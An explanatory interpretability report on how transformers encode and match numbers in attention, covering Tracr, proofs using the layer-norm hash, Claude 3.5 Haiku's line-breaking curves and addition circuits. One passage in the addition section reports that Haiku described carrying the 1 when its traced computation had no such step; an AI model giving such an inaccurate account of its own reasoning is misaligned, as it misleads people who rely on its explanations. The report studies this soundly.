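Researchers who study what transformers can compute in principle use the quadratic score to look up a token by its position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, describes position codes that contain i and i² for this purpose. A well-known proof by Pérez and colleagues, described in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), instead changes the score to the negative absolute value of a dot product. With that score, even a plain magnitude code can find an equal value, because −|q − k| is highest when k equals q. Standard attention heads don't apply a negative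 absolute value between the dot product and the softmax.

### Place codes can hold any relation

If the query and key both use a one-hot place code, the score for query q and key k is the entry W(q, k) of the QK matrix. If W is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. If W has a 1 wherever k is greater than q, the head attends equally to all keys above the query, which a magnitude code can't do. W can also encode relations such as "within 3 of" or "has the same last digit as".

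With this freedom, a table for 100 values has 10,000 entries to learn, and training on one pair of values adjusts only that pair's entry. A head's dimensions also limit the rank of the table, so a head with 64 dimensions can't represent the exact identity matrix for 100 values. As with GPT-2's logits, a few dimensions are enough for the broad shape of a greater-than table but not for an equality table. The softmax doesn't require an exact table, though. The quadratic score has rank two and gives the highest score to the same value as the identity matrix does.

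A thermometer code can do both tasks with simple weights. The dot product of two thermometer vectors counts the units that are on in both, which is min(q, k). This score rises with k until k = q and then stays level, so all keys from q upwards tie for the maximum. Subtracting k/2, half the number of active units in the key, gives q/2 − |q − k|/2, which peaks at k = q.

A compiler for transformers uses both place codes and magnitude codes, but it allows only place codes in attention scores. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe this compiler, which turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) describes, in which the programmer defines an attention pattern by a condition such as "equal to" or "at most". Tracr stores each variable in one of two ways:

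- A categorical variable is a one-hot vector in its own set of dimensions.
- A numerical variable is a magnitude along one dimension.

Numerical variables take up less space, and a head can average them across positions. But queries and keys must be categorical, because the compiler writes the condition into the QK matrix as a table. Keys that meet the condition score 1 and the rest score 0. The token that marks the beginning of the text scores ½, so it receives the attention when no key meets the condition. The compiler then multiplies all scores by 100, which leaves the lower-scoring keys with almost no attention.

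Tracr's sorting program uses an ordering table followed by an equality table. Suppose the input is 30, 10, 20. The first head attends from each number to the smaller ones and to the beginning token, which scores 1 in this head. For 20, the only smaller number is 10, so the beginning token gets half the attention. In general it gets 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of smaller numbers. This share is a magnitude, and an MLP converts it into w. For 20, w is 1, which is its position in the sorted list if counting starts at 0. At each position, a second head then attends to the number whose w equals that position.

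The compiler can use tables because it knows every value a variable can take before it builds the model. This limits the text to a maximum length, which *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) lists among Tracr's unrealistic assumptions. Lindner and colleagues also warn that results in compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Tracr is therefore good evidence about what the two codes make possible, but not about which one a trained model uses.

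### How far ahead the right key is

If all code vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two equals 1 minus half the squared distance between them. If the vectors are also distinct, the identity matrix is enough to match equal values, because only the matching key scores 1. The difficulty is that the score gap, the difference between this score and the next highest, may be small.

The next table compares codes for the values 0 to 199 when the query is 100. The last column gives the factor by which the head must multiply the dot products to put 99% of its attention on the right key, assuming every value occurs once among the keys.

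| Unit-length code | Dimensions | Score gap | Multiplier for 99% of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot place code | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| Place code with similarity ½ between neighbours | 200 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Eight binary digits, each +1 or −1 before scaling | 8 | 0.25 | 26 |
| One circle of period 200 | 2 | 0.0005 | 10,700 |
| The pair (n, 100), scaled to length 1 | 2 | 0.00001 | 420,000 |
| The pair (n, 1), scaled to length 1 | 2 | 0.000000005 | 1.1 billion |

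Overlap between neighbours only raises the multiplier a place code needs from 10 to 11. The increase is small because the one-hot code already has to outweigh 199 other values at once, and the broader code brings only two of them closer.

Binary digits use far fewer dimensions. One construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) matches binary numbers by their dot product. But numbers with similar binary codes can be far apart in value. In eight-digit binary, 100 differs from 36 in only one digit and from 99 in three, so a noisy match can return a value far from the right one.

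The two-dimensional codes need such large multipliers because a smooth score is flat at its peak. If neighbouring keys are a small distance δ apart, the score gap is only δ²/2. When finding the largest value, the gap is proportional to δ, so a smaller multiplier is enough. With a magnitude code scaled to run from −1 to 1, a multiplier of about 460 puts 99% of the attention on the largest of the same 200 values. Finding an equal value with the circle takes a multiplier 23 times as large.

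The difference grows with the range. Doubling the number of values doubles the multiplier for finding the largest but quadruples the multiplier for matching on a circle that covers the new range. For the pair (n, 1), doubling the query increases the multiplier sixteenfold. For a one-hot code, doubling the number of values adds only 0.7 to the multiplier.

A large multiplier has to come from the lengths of the query and key vectors. In a head with 64 dimensions, the usual division by √d removes a factor of 8, so both vectors would need a length of about 290 to reach the circle's multiplier of 10,700. The multiplier also amplifies errors. At 10,700, the right key scores 5.3 higher than its neighbours, but a stray component of 0.001 in a key's vector can change its score by up to 10.7. With the one-hot code, the same component changes the score by at most 0.01.

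Adding a faster circle greatly widens the gap in attention scores. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model receives a list of key–value pairs and has to return the value for a given key. They placed 1,000 possible keys on circles and measured the gap after dividing the scores by √d. With one circle, the gap was 0.000010. Adding a circle that turns 88 times over the same range increased it to 0.007698, the largest gap possible with two circles.

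Neighbouring values are 32° apart on the fast circle, so they are easy to distinguish. Values that nearly coincide on the fast circle are at least 11 steps apart on the slow one. With both circles, the wrong key with the closest score is 23 steps away from the right key instead of next to it. Random errors would therefore tend to be larger, though much less common.

With weights set by hand, all of the codes in Hampe and colleagues' tests, including the one with a single circle, reached 100% accuracy on lists of 100 pairs once the multiplier was large enough. Codes with more circles needed a smaller multiplier. Training was harder. Models with one circle each for the key and the value, or four dimensions in total, stayed near chance even when training started from the hand-built solution. With eight dimensions, models that started from that solution exceeded 99%, but randomly initialised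 ones performed poorly. With 16 dimensions, both kinds succeeded.

The keys in these experiments are arbitrary tokens, so the results concern how hard matching is rather than how models store quantities. Hampe and colleagues also found that randomly initialised models with 8 or 16 dimensions developed a wave of the longest period across the token numbering. This is puzzling because the task treats all tokens alike, so nothing in it should make tokens with neighbouring numbers similar.

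### Exact matching in proofs about transformers

The code with by far the smallest gap in the table is a standard tool in theoretical work, where it is called the layer-norm hash. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) introduced it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* to prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, by generating intermediate tokens. The simulation has to match numbers to retrieve information it stored earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal note that one-hot codes handle matching easily within a finite set, but the numbers in this simulation have no fixed upper limit.

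Their numbers also come in different units. A head that counts by attending equally to all earlier positions produces an average, so a count of 3 appears as 0.3 at position 10 and as 0.06 at position 50. The two magnitudes differ although the counts are equal. The hash solves this by including the unit alongside the count:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y), scaled to length 1.

The inputs are x = 0.3 and y = 0.1 at position 10, and x = 0.06 and y = 0.02 at position 50. Both pairs point in the direction of (3, 1), so scaling each to length 1 gives the same vector. The negative copies, −x and −y, make the average of the four numbers zero, so subtracting the average in layer normalisation has no effect. The dot product of two hashes is 1 exactly when the two counts are equal.

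Normalisation maps a magnitude code onto a quarter circle. The hash of n has the same direction as (n, 1), which turns from 0° to 90° as n grows from zero to infinity. The values 0 to 10 take up 84°, and all larger values share the remaining 6°. Replacing the 1 with 100 spreads the values 0 to 199 more evenly, which is why the gap at 100 is about 2,500 times larger for (n, 100) than for (n, 1). This constant can't be chosen in advance for the hash because its numbers have no fixed range.

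Standard transformers also apply layer normalisation, which bends the straight lines assumed in the algebra, so a magnitude plus a constant could in principle support matching in them. Merrill and Sabharwal make this easier by letting each layer select a few coordinates before it normalises. A standard layer normalises the whole residual stream, so the amount of bending also depends on everything else stored there.

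Li and colleagues calculate that the hash's score gap for numbers up to T is at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²). The true gap near T = 100 is about twice this bound, which is still too small for ordinary hardware. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the scores for 100 and 101 both round to 1. The proofs avoid this problem by letting the precision grow with the length of the text. Most of them also replace the softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small its lead. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses the hash under the same assumption.

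Hard attention allows even smaller gaps. A construction in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) finds the position after i by giving each position j a score that includes cos(π(2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ)/10). A separate term rules out half of the positions, including i. The gap between the score of position i + 1 and the second-highest score shrinks by a factor of four each time i increases by 1, and is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at i = 20.

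Such constructions need larger scores to work with a softmax. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) gets them by multiplying the scores by a growing factor or by using position codes that grow without limit. Yang and colleagues mention position codes with terms as high as i³, which make the right position's lead in score grow with the length of the text.

A trained model has fixed weights, and its layer normalisation limits how large its scores can get. Qiao, Yu and colleagues show in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that in a fixed transformer with bounded scores, the largest weight any one position can receive falls in inverse proportion to the length of the text. For example, if the right key's score can exceed the others by at most 10, that key gets less than half of the attention once there are more than about 22,000 other positions. This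 limit applies to every code, including one-hot codes, but it matters at much shorter lengths when the score gap is small.

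## Matching two quantities by rotating one number curve onto another

Claude 3.5 Haiku matches two quantities in an attention score when it breaks lines in fixed-width text. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to produce a newline whenever the next word won't fit. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Haiku does this.

In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the text breaks off after 42, just before the name of a chemical element. If the element has atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. If it has atomic number 13, the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the correct next token is a newline. To predict this, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. The input gives none of these directly, because tokens come without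 character counts and the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, each of which ended because another word would have been too long.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### The curve behind a good linear probe

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about five characters. The result suggests a magnitude code, but a representation that follows a curved path can give an equally good fit.

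A dictionary of sparse features instead contains ten features that each respond to a limited range of counts, such as 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for another. At most counts, two features are active, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The average activations for the 150 counts trace the curve in six dimensions described earlier. In the first three dimensions, the curve resembles a helix. Position along a helix's axis rises steadily, which is enough for a regression to predict the count.

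The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation. Activations reconstructed from the ten features alone closely follow the curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Similar ranges appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the preference for sparse activity may have favoured limited ranges, as it may have for the transcoder features for years.

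Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. When they set the curve's main dimensions to zero in one early layer, the loss rose considerably where the next token was a newline, but not elsewhere. They then changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. They did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

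Attention heads contribute more than the MLPs to building the curve, with about four times the effect on the count. Each important head in layer 0 writes almost entirely along one direction. It uses the previous newline as an attention sink for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it promotes counts from 5 to 20. It then promotes counts around 40, adjusted for the length of the recent tokens. Other heads switch at other points. The sum of their outputs bends, as a thermometer code does, because different stretches of the line move it in different directions. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

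These heads depend on finding the right newline, so other delimiters can disrupt them. In file comparisons, "@@" marks the start of a changed passage, where it makes sense to restart the count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the newline prediction became unreliable. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code delimiters, and strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

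### Open models have a simpler curve

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives results for the layer where a linear probe best predicted the count, and the share of newlines the model placed correctly.

| Model | Best layer | Linear probe R² | Variance in first three dimensions | Newlines predicted correctly |
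|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% (Gemma-3 family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% (GPT-2 family) |

The larger models have a smooth curve, and features with bump-shaped tuning curves again cover the whole range of counts. Several details of the Haiku study did not replicate. The count was never clearest in the first two layers, three dimensions held most of the variance, and the next three showed a less consistent pattern. GPT-2 has only a weak version of the signal. The data may explain part of the difference from Haiku, because T-Tech used a single width.

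Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m places far more newlines correctly than the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech attributes this gap to training data. Placing newlines correctly also takes more than a count that a probe can read. The two Pythia models in the table have similar probe scores, but the larger one is nearly twice as accurate, so the smaller one probably fails at a later step.

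T-Tech's analysis is correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also found that the count was represented most clearly at layer 5, on a helix-like curve with 96.8% of its variance in three dimensions. Removing these three dimensions sharply increased line-breaking error at every width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

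For widths up to 300, Llama's line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average, and fine-tuning on newline prediction reduced this error to 4.6. When Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's cleaner helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Llama needs these dimensions to break lines, but noise in them is probably not what limits its accuracy.

### Heads that detect the end of a line

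At each newline token, Haiku uses a second number curve to represent the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. To compare the two curves, they trained a classifier for each possible count and each possible width, and used each classifier's weights as the direction for its value.

In the residual stream, the direction for a count of 60 is most similar to the direction for a width of 60, but the cosine similarity between count and width directions never exceeds about 0.25. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, align the two curves. After a boundary head's QK matrix transforms both, the direction for count i has a cosine similarity of about 1 with the direction for width i + s, where s is a small offset. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.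 Because of this alignment, the boundary head attends from the current token to the newline when the line is a few characters short of its limit, and the same matrix works at any width.

A cosine near 1 is less remarkable if the head keeps only two or three dimensions of each curve, because two curves that go round the same circle pass through the same directions. The orderly offset is more informative than the high cosine.

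Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually about three per layer. Each responds most strongly at a different number of characters remaining, and the responses overlap. One head can't determine the number by itself, because its response rises to a peak and then falls, taking the same values on both sides. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, and the other heads distinguish these cases.

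The output of a single boundary head lies almost on a straight line, because the head mostly writes one vector in varying amounts. The three heads write in different directions, so their sum follows a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. In effect, each head is a broad unit in a new place code for the characters remaining. Removing the two dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly at newlines. Replacing the values in those dimensions with the average values for a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line in the aluminum example.

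Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the three countdown heads of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One head is most active early in a sentence of a requested length, another in the middle and the third just before the end. The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. For example, after two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and patched in activations from the closing delimiters of strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

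In these prompts, the keys trace a curve as string length changes, and the queries trace a similar curve as the current position changes. A query and a key are most similar when position and length are equal. All three heads share keys, so the differences between the heads have to come from their queries. The patching shows that the delimiters carry the length, but the evidence that the two curves align is observational.

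### How a linear map slides a curve along itself

A QK matrix can only apply a linear map, and the same map has to shift every count by the same amount. Circles make this possible. On a circle of period P, rotating by an angle of 2πs/P takes every value n to n + s. If a code consists of several circles, the matrix rotates each by its own angle. The score between count i and width k is then

score(i, k) = Σ aₚ cos(2π(k − i − s)/P),

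where the sum runs over the periods P and the weights aₚ are positive. The score depends only on the characters remaining, k − i, and peaks when they equal s. A head with another offset needs only different angles.

The squeezed place code for ten digits, from the start of this report, works the same way. Before squeezing, a linear operation changes each digit's vector into the next digit's by moving every coordinate along one place. All digits have the same relation to their neighbours, so this operation changes the phase of each wave around the ring but not its period. It therefore still works after squeezing, when only the constant and the circles of periods 10 and 5 remain. If we rotate the first circle by 36° and the second by 72°, the rotated vector for 3 has a score of 1 with the vector for 4 and 0.70 with the original vectors for 3 and 5. Gurnee and colleagues prove the general version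 of this result.

Most strongly curved paths can't be slid along themselves by a matrix. To slide a curve by one step, a matrix A has to satisfy x(n + 1) = A x(n) for every n. In six dimensions, if the first six points are independent, the first seven points determine A and hence all the points after them. A curve through 150 freely chosen points would almost certainly not satisfy the equation. The curves that do satisfy it combine waves, exponentials and powers of n. If all the points also have the same length, the curve can't grow or decay, so it contains only waves and constants. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all other points. These points formed rippled curves like Haiku's, but in general no linear map slides them.

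Two heads with different offsets are evidence that the count curve can slide along itself. If one head's matrix maps the count curve onto the width curve with an offset of 5 and the other's does so with an offset of 12, applying the second matrix and then undoing the first moves the count curve along itself by 7.

Haiku's curve is only approximately of this kind. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as that number of dimensions can. But its features respond to wider ranges at higher counts, so ten characters cover less of the curve near the end of a long line than near the start. A rotation that shifts all points by the same distance along such a curve would shift high counts by more characters. Gurnee and colleagues report an average offset for each head, so the offset could still grow with the count.

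### Previous-token heads use the slope of the curve

Token position is another quantity that attention heads have to shift, since many attend to the previous token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, and Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that these vectors form a helix. A head could attend to the previous token by rotating this helix back one step.

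Some heads behave as the sliding formula predicts. According to *positional kernels of attention heads*, the positional part of attention in several first-layer heads of GPT-2 small depends on the distance between two tokens rather than on where they are in the text. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares heads that look one and two tokens back in a small two-layer model. With a helical position code, these two heads would need to differ only in their angle of rotation.

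With a one-step rotation, though, the tokens on either side of the target score almost as high as the target itself, a common weakness of smooth matching scores. Early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small seem to avoid this by using the slope of the curve. They effectively rotate the circle by a quarter turn, so the score rises steadily through the current position. The causal mask prevents attention to later tokens. The current token would still score higher than the previous one, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

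On a circle of period 200, this method puts the previous token 0.031 ahead of the token before it, about 64 times the lead from a one-step rotation. The method should also fail when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then matches the current one.

GPT-2's most precise previous-token head, head 11 of layer 4, seems to combine the outputs of these earlier heads. Averaging the learned position vectors in groups of ten makes the positions within each group identical, but it barely changes the head's attention pattern. Earlier layers can recover the order of nearby tokens because each token has access only to those before it. So even where positions lie on a helix, a head can use the curve to find the largest allowed value instead of an equal one.

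### Does boundary detection need a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why Haiku uses extra dimensions. First, Haiku can rotate a curve so that a dot product peaks when only a few characters remain. In one dimension, they argue, multiplying the count by the width gives a score that keeps rising, with no natural threshold. Second, a curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart without making the activations very long.

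The first reason is correct for a plain product of two magnitudes, but it doesn't show that a model needs a curve to detect the end of a line. If a constant is available, a linear map can shift a straight line too, by adding s times the constant to n. Detecting a boundary doesn't require a score that peaks at a match, so a head could use the earlier comparison against an attention sink and give the newline the score

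a(i − k + s),

while the sink scores zero. With s = 5 and a = 1, the newline gets 0.7% of the attention when ten characters remain, 50% when five remain and 99.3% at the limit. This assumes a single newline and no other competition. With ten earlier newlines of the same width, the head would switch on 2.3 characters sooner.

Alternatively, a head could copy the width to the current position, where a neuron could compute the difference and apply a threshold. Qwen2.5 compares two numbers similarly. Several heads or neurons with different cutoffs would produce a thermometer code for the characters remaining, and later layers could read any value from that code. The bumps in the responses of Haiku's boundary heads show that it uses matching, but they don't show that matching is necessary for the task.

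Resolution is a stronger argument for using a curve. After normalisation, a straight line covers at most 180° as seen from the origin, so if it holds 150 counts, neighbouring counts are at most 1.2° apart on average. Three equally weighted circles that turn once, twice and three times every 200 characters fit into six dimensions and put every pair of neighbouring counts 3.9° apart.

The extra distance also makes attention scores more sensitive. If queries and keys have a length of at most 1, the subtraction above can change the score by at most 0.0067 per character over a range of 150. With the three circles, the score changes by 0.054 per character 16 characters from its peak, about eight times as fast. At the peak, moving by one character changes the score by only 0.0023, less than with the straight line. Having heads with different offsets is therefore useful, because one head can be on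 a steep part of its response where another is flat. Haiku's heads fit this pattern. The first varies most at 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters remaining, the second at 10 to 20, and the third at 5 to 15.

But a longer curve helps only if later components use more than one of its dimensions, and a linear comparison of two numbers uses only one. The two reasons are therefore connected, because the extra resolution is useful to a head that matches points on the curve but of little use to one that subtracts magnitudes.

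It is also unclear how much resolution the task requires. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model has to distinguish neighbouring counts, because one character can decide whether a word fits. But the classifiers they trained on the activations after layer 1 are typically off by five characters. Later layers sharpen the representation, and some of the error may come from the classifiers, but this early count is far too rough to separate 42 from 43.

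### Deciding whether the next word fits

If ten characters remain on a line, a three-letter word will fit but a twelve-letter word won't, so the decision to break the line also depends on the length of the next word. Late in the network, Haiku combines the characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to predict. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature activates when the next word would exceed the limit. It takes its two strongest inputs from a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching boundary, and it raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word just fits.

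To find the geometry behind these features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the network for each remaining length and each next-token length from 1 to 15 characters. The averages for the two quantities form curves that bend only moderately and lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If you add the vector for each remaining length to the vector for each next-token length, a plane separates the sums where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

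This is the additive comparison F(a) + G(b) again. It works despite the bends because each curve still rises steadily along one direction. Nearly orthogonal subspaces are enough for a readout to weight one quantity without disturbing the other. The small range also helps, because a straight line can separate fifteen values more easily than 150, and by this stage the model no longer needs the full count or width.

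On real text, the plane distinguishes positions where the line should break from those where it shouldn't with an AUC of 0.91. This means that if we pick one position of each kind at random, the one that needs a newline gets the higher score 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word, because the averages use the word that actually follows, which the model may not have predicted. The plane also doesn't account for the complication of words that consist of several tokens.

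The model also seems to compare the remaining space mainly with its most likely next word. A more thorough method would give the newline the probability of every word too long to fit and leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the predictions at the end of a line with and without newlines in the prompt, and found that the two distributions were quite different. Some of the late features do lower the probability of long tokens in general, which helps if the expected word is wrong.

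Line breaking therefore relies on both kinds of computation. Haiku first finds the space remaining by matching two large quantities on curves. It then compares that space with the word length, using directions along which both rise steadily.

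## Modular and carry arithmetic: where one code is not enough

Addition is harder to do with a single code than either step of Haiku's line breaking, because the digits of the answer depend on the sum in two different ways. To add 36 and 59, you need the units digit of 6 + 9, which is 5, and the carry, which is 1 because 6 + 9 is at least 10. The carry depends on whether a magnitude reaches a threshold, while the units digit returns to zero whenever the sum reaches a multiple of ten.

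### The units digit and the carry in each code

With a magnitude code, addition needs only one linear readout, which gives the sum s = a + b. If a and b are single digits, the two-neuron step ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) gives the carry, and subtracting ten times the carry from s gives the units digit.

Computing the units digit takes more neurons or more layers when the numbers are longer. As the sum s grows, its units digit climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0 at every multiple of ten, forming a sawtooth. Two numbers up to 99 have sums up to 198, so the sawtooth has 19 drops and takes 38 neurons in a single layer. A deeper network could subtract 160 if the sum is at least 160, then do the same with 80, 40, 20 and 10. This takes only ten neurons, but they have to be in five successive layers. Both versions need a very precise sum, because the sawtooth falls by nine between 89 and 90. If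 the sum should be 90 but comes out as 89.6, the units digit comes out as 3.6 instead of 0.

A circle of period 10 gives each digit its own angle, in steps of 36°, so adding digits means adding angles. The digits 3 and 4 are at 108° and 144°, which add up to 252°, the angle of 7. Adding angles also gives the last digit of the sum for longer numbers, since a number like 36 has the same angle as its last digit, 6. But 8 and 9 are at 288° and 324°, which add up to 612°, or 252° after a full turn. The circle gives 7 for both 3 + 4 and 8 + 9, so it loses the carry.

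A place code can produce both the units digit and the carry from a table. If p_a is the unit for the first digit and q_b the unit for the second, the neuron ReLU(p_a + q_b − 1) is active only for that pair of digits, so its output weights can be set to give any units digit and any carry. The table has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, but it would have 10,000 if each number up to 99 had its own unit. The larger table would also be harder to learn because each entry would appear less often. The units digits are 6 and 9 in one of every 100 random additions, while 36 and 59 occur together in one of every 10,000.

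| Code | Adding a and b | Units digit, numbers up to 99 | Carry from two single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | No neurons | 38 neurons | 2 neurons |
| Circle of period 10 | Needs a nonlinear step | Given by the angle | Lost |
| Place code for each digit | Table of 100 pairs | Same table | Same table |

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

A network can avoid computing the carry if it combines two of these codes. Suppose it has the exact units digit of 36 + 59, which is 5, and a rough estimate of the sum, such as 92. The numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The closest to 92 is 95, at a distance of 3, while 85 is at a distance of 7. In general, if the estimate is off by e, every wrong candidate is at least 10 − e away from it, so the right answer is closest whenever e is less than 5. As a formula, with estimate ŝ and units digit u,

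answer = u + 10 × round((ŝ − u)/10).

This means the magnitude needs only a tenth of the precision. If the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right sum only 20% of the time. Knowing the exact units digit as well raises this to 99%.

The softmax can do the rounding, so the two paths only need to add their outputs. Suppose the rough estimate ŝ gives each candidate y a logit of −(y − ŝ)²/20, which is linear in ŝ apart from a term that all candidates share. If the units digit adds 10 to the logit of every candidate that ends in 5, then 95 beats 85 by 2 logits when the estimate is 92, and by 5 when it is exactly 95.

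The rough estimate has to use more than the tens digits, though. If a network replaces 36 and 59 with the midpoints of 30–39 and 50–59, it gets 34.5 + 54.5 = 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is then 85, the answer you get if you forget the carry. Ranges of five numbers are narrow enough, because the error can never exceed 4. With 35–39 and 55–59, the estimate is 37 + 57 = 94, and the nearest number ending in 5 is the correct sum, 95. A coarse place code with 20 such ranges for each number needs a table of 400 pairs. Adding the 100 pairs of units digits makes 500 entries, compared with 10,000 for a table of all the sums.

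Researchers at Anthropic found a scheme of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and traced the transcoder features that lead to the answer 95 after the prompt "calc: 36+59=". On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Both paths raise the logit of 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the traced features contain no such step.

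Each feature in the rough path is active only over a limited range of numbers, so the path isn't strictly a magnitude code. Its lookup features correspond to the table of coarse ranges, and the units path corresponds to the table of digit pairs.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, the volume number 36 helps determine the year, because the volumes count from 1959 and 36 + 59 gives 95. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the units table. This is good evidence that the model uses the units path. The evidence is weaker that these features are the best way to divide up the computation, because the transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22%, and the researchers caution that other divisions may be simpler.

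### Number helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the representations instead of the features. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component of its activations for 0 to 99 was nearly linear in the number.

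They combined these findings in one formula, which represents a number a by its value and its positions on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value, plus a sine and a cosine for each circle, makes nine functions of a. They call the combination a generalised helix because a line plus one circle is a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum and replaced the model's activations at that number with the helix fitted to the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with the original number's actual activations, the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a degree-nine polynomial. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

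| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

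The helix does better than the principal components on addition and subtraction, although the principal components capture more of the variance. Removing the helix dimensions damages addition about as much as removing the whole vector, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect. The polynomial does as well as the helix on integer division. This makes sense because dividing by 5 and rounding down depends on where a number lies among thresholds, and a smooth function of magnitude preserves most of that information.

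The row for odd and even is harder to interpret. A polynomial of degree nine can't alternate between odd and even a hundred times, yet it gives almost the same rise as the actual activations, so the measure must be measuring something other than parity in this row.

Leaving the line out of the helix reduces the effect on addition by only about 5%. Addition may still need a rough magnitude, because the circle of period 100 also provides one. That circle goes round only once between 0 and 99, and its sine component overlaps with the line in GPT-J. The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 provide the units digit, so the helix contains both parts of the rough-plus-exact scheme.

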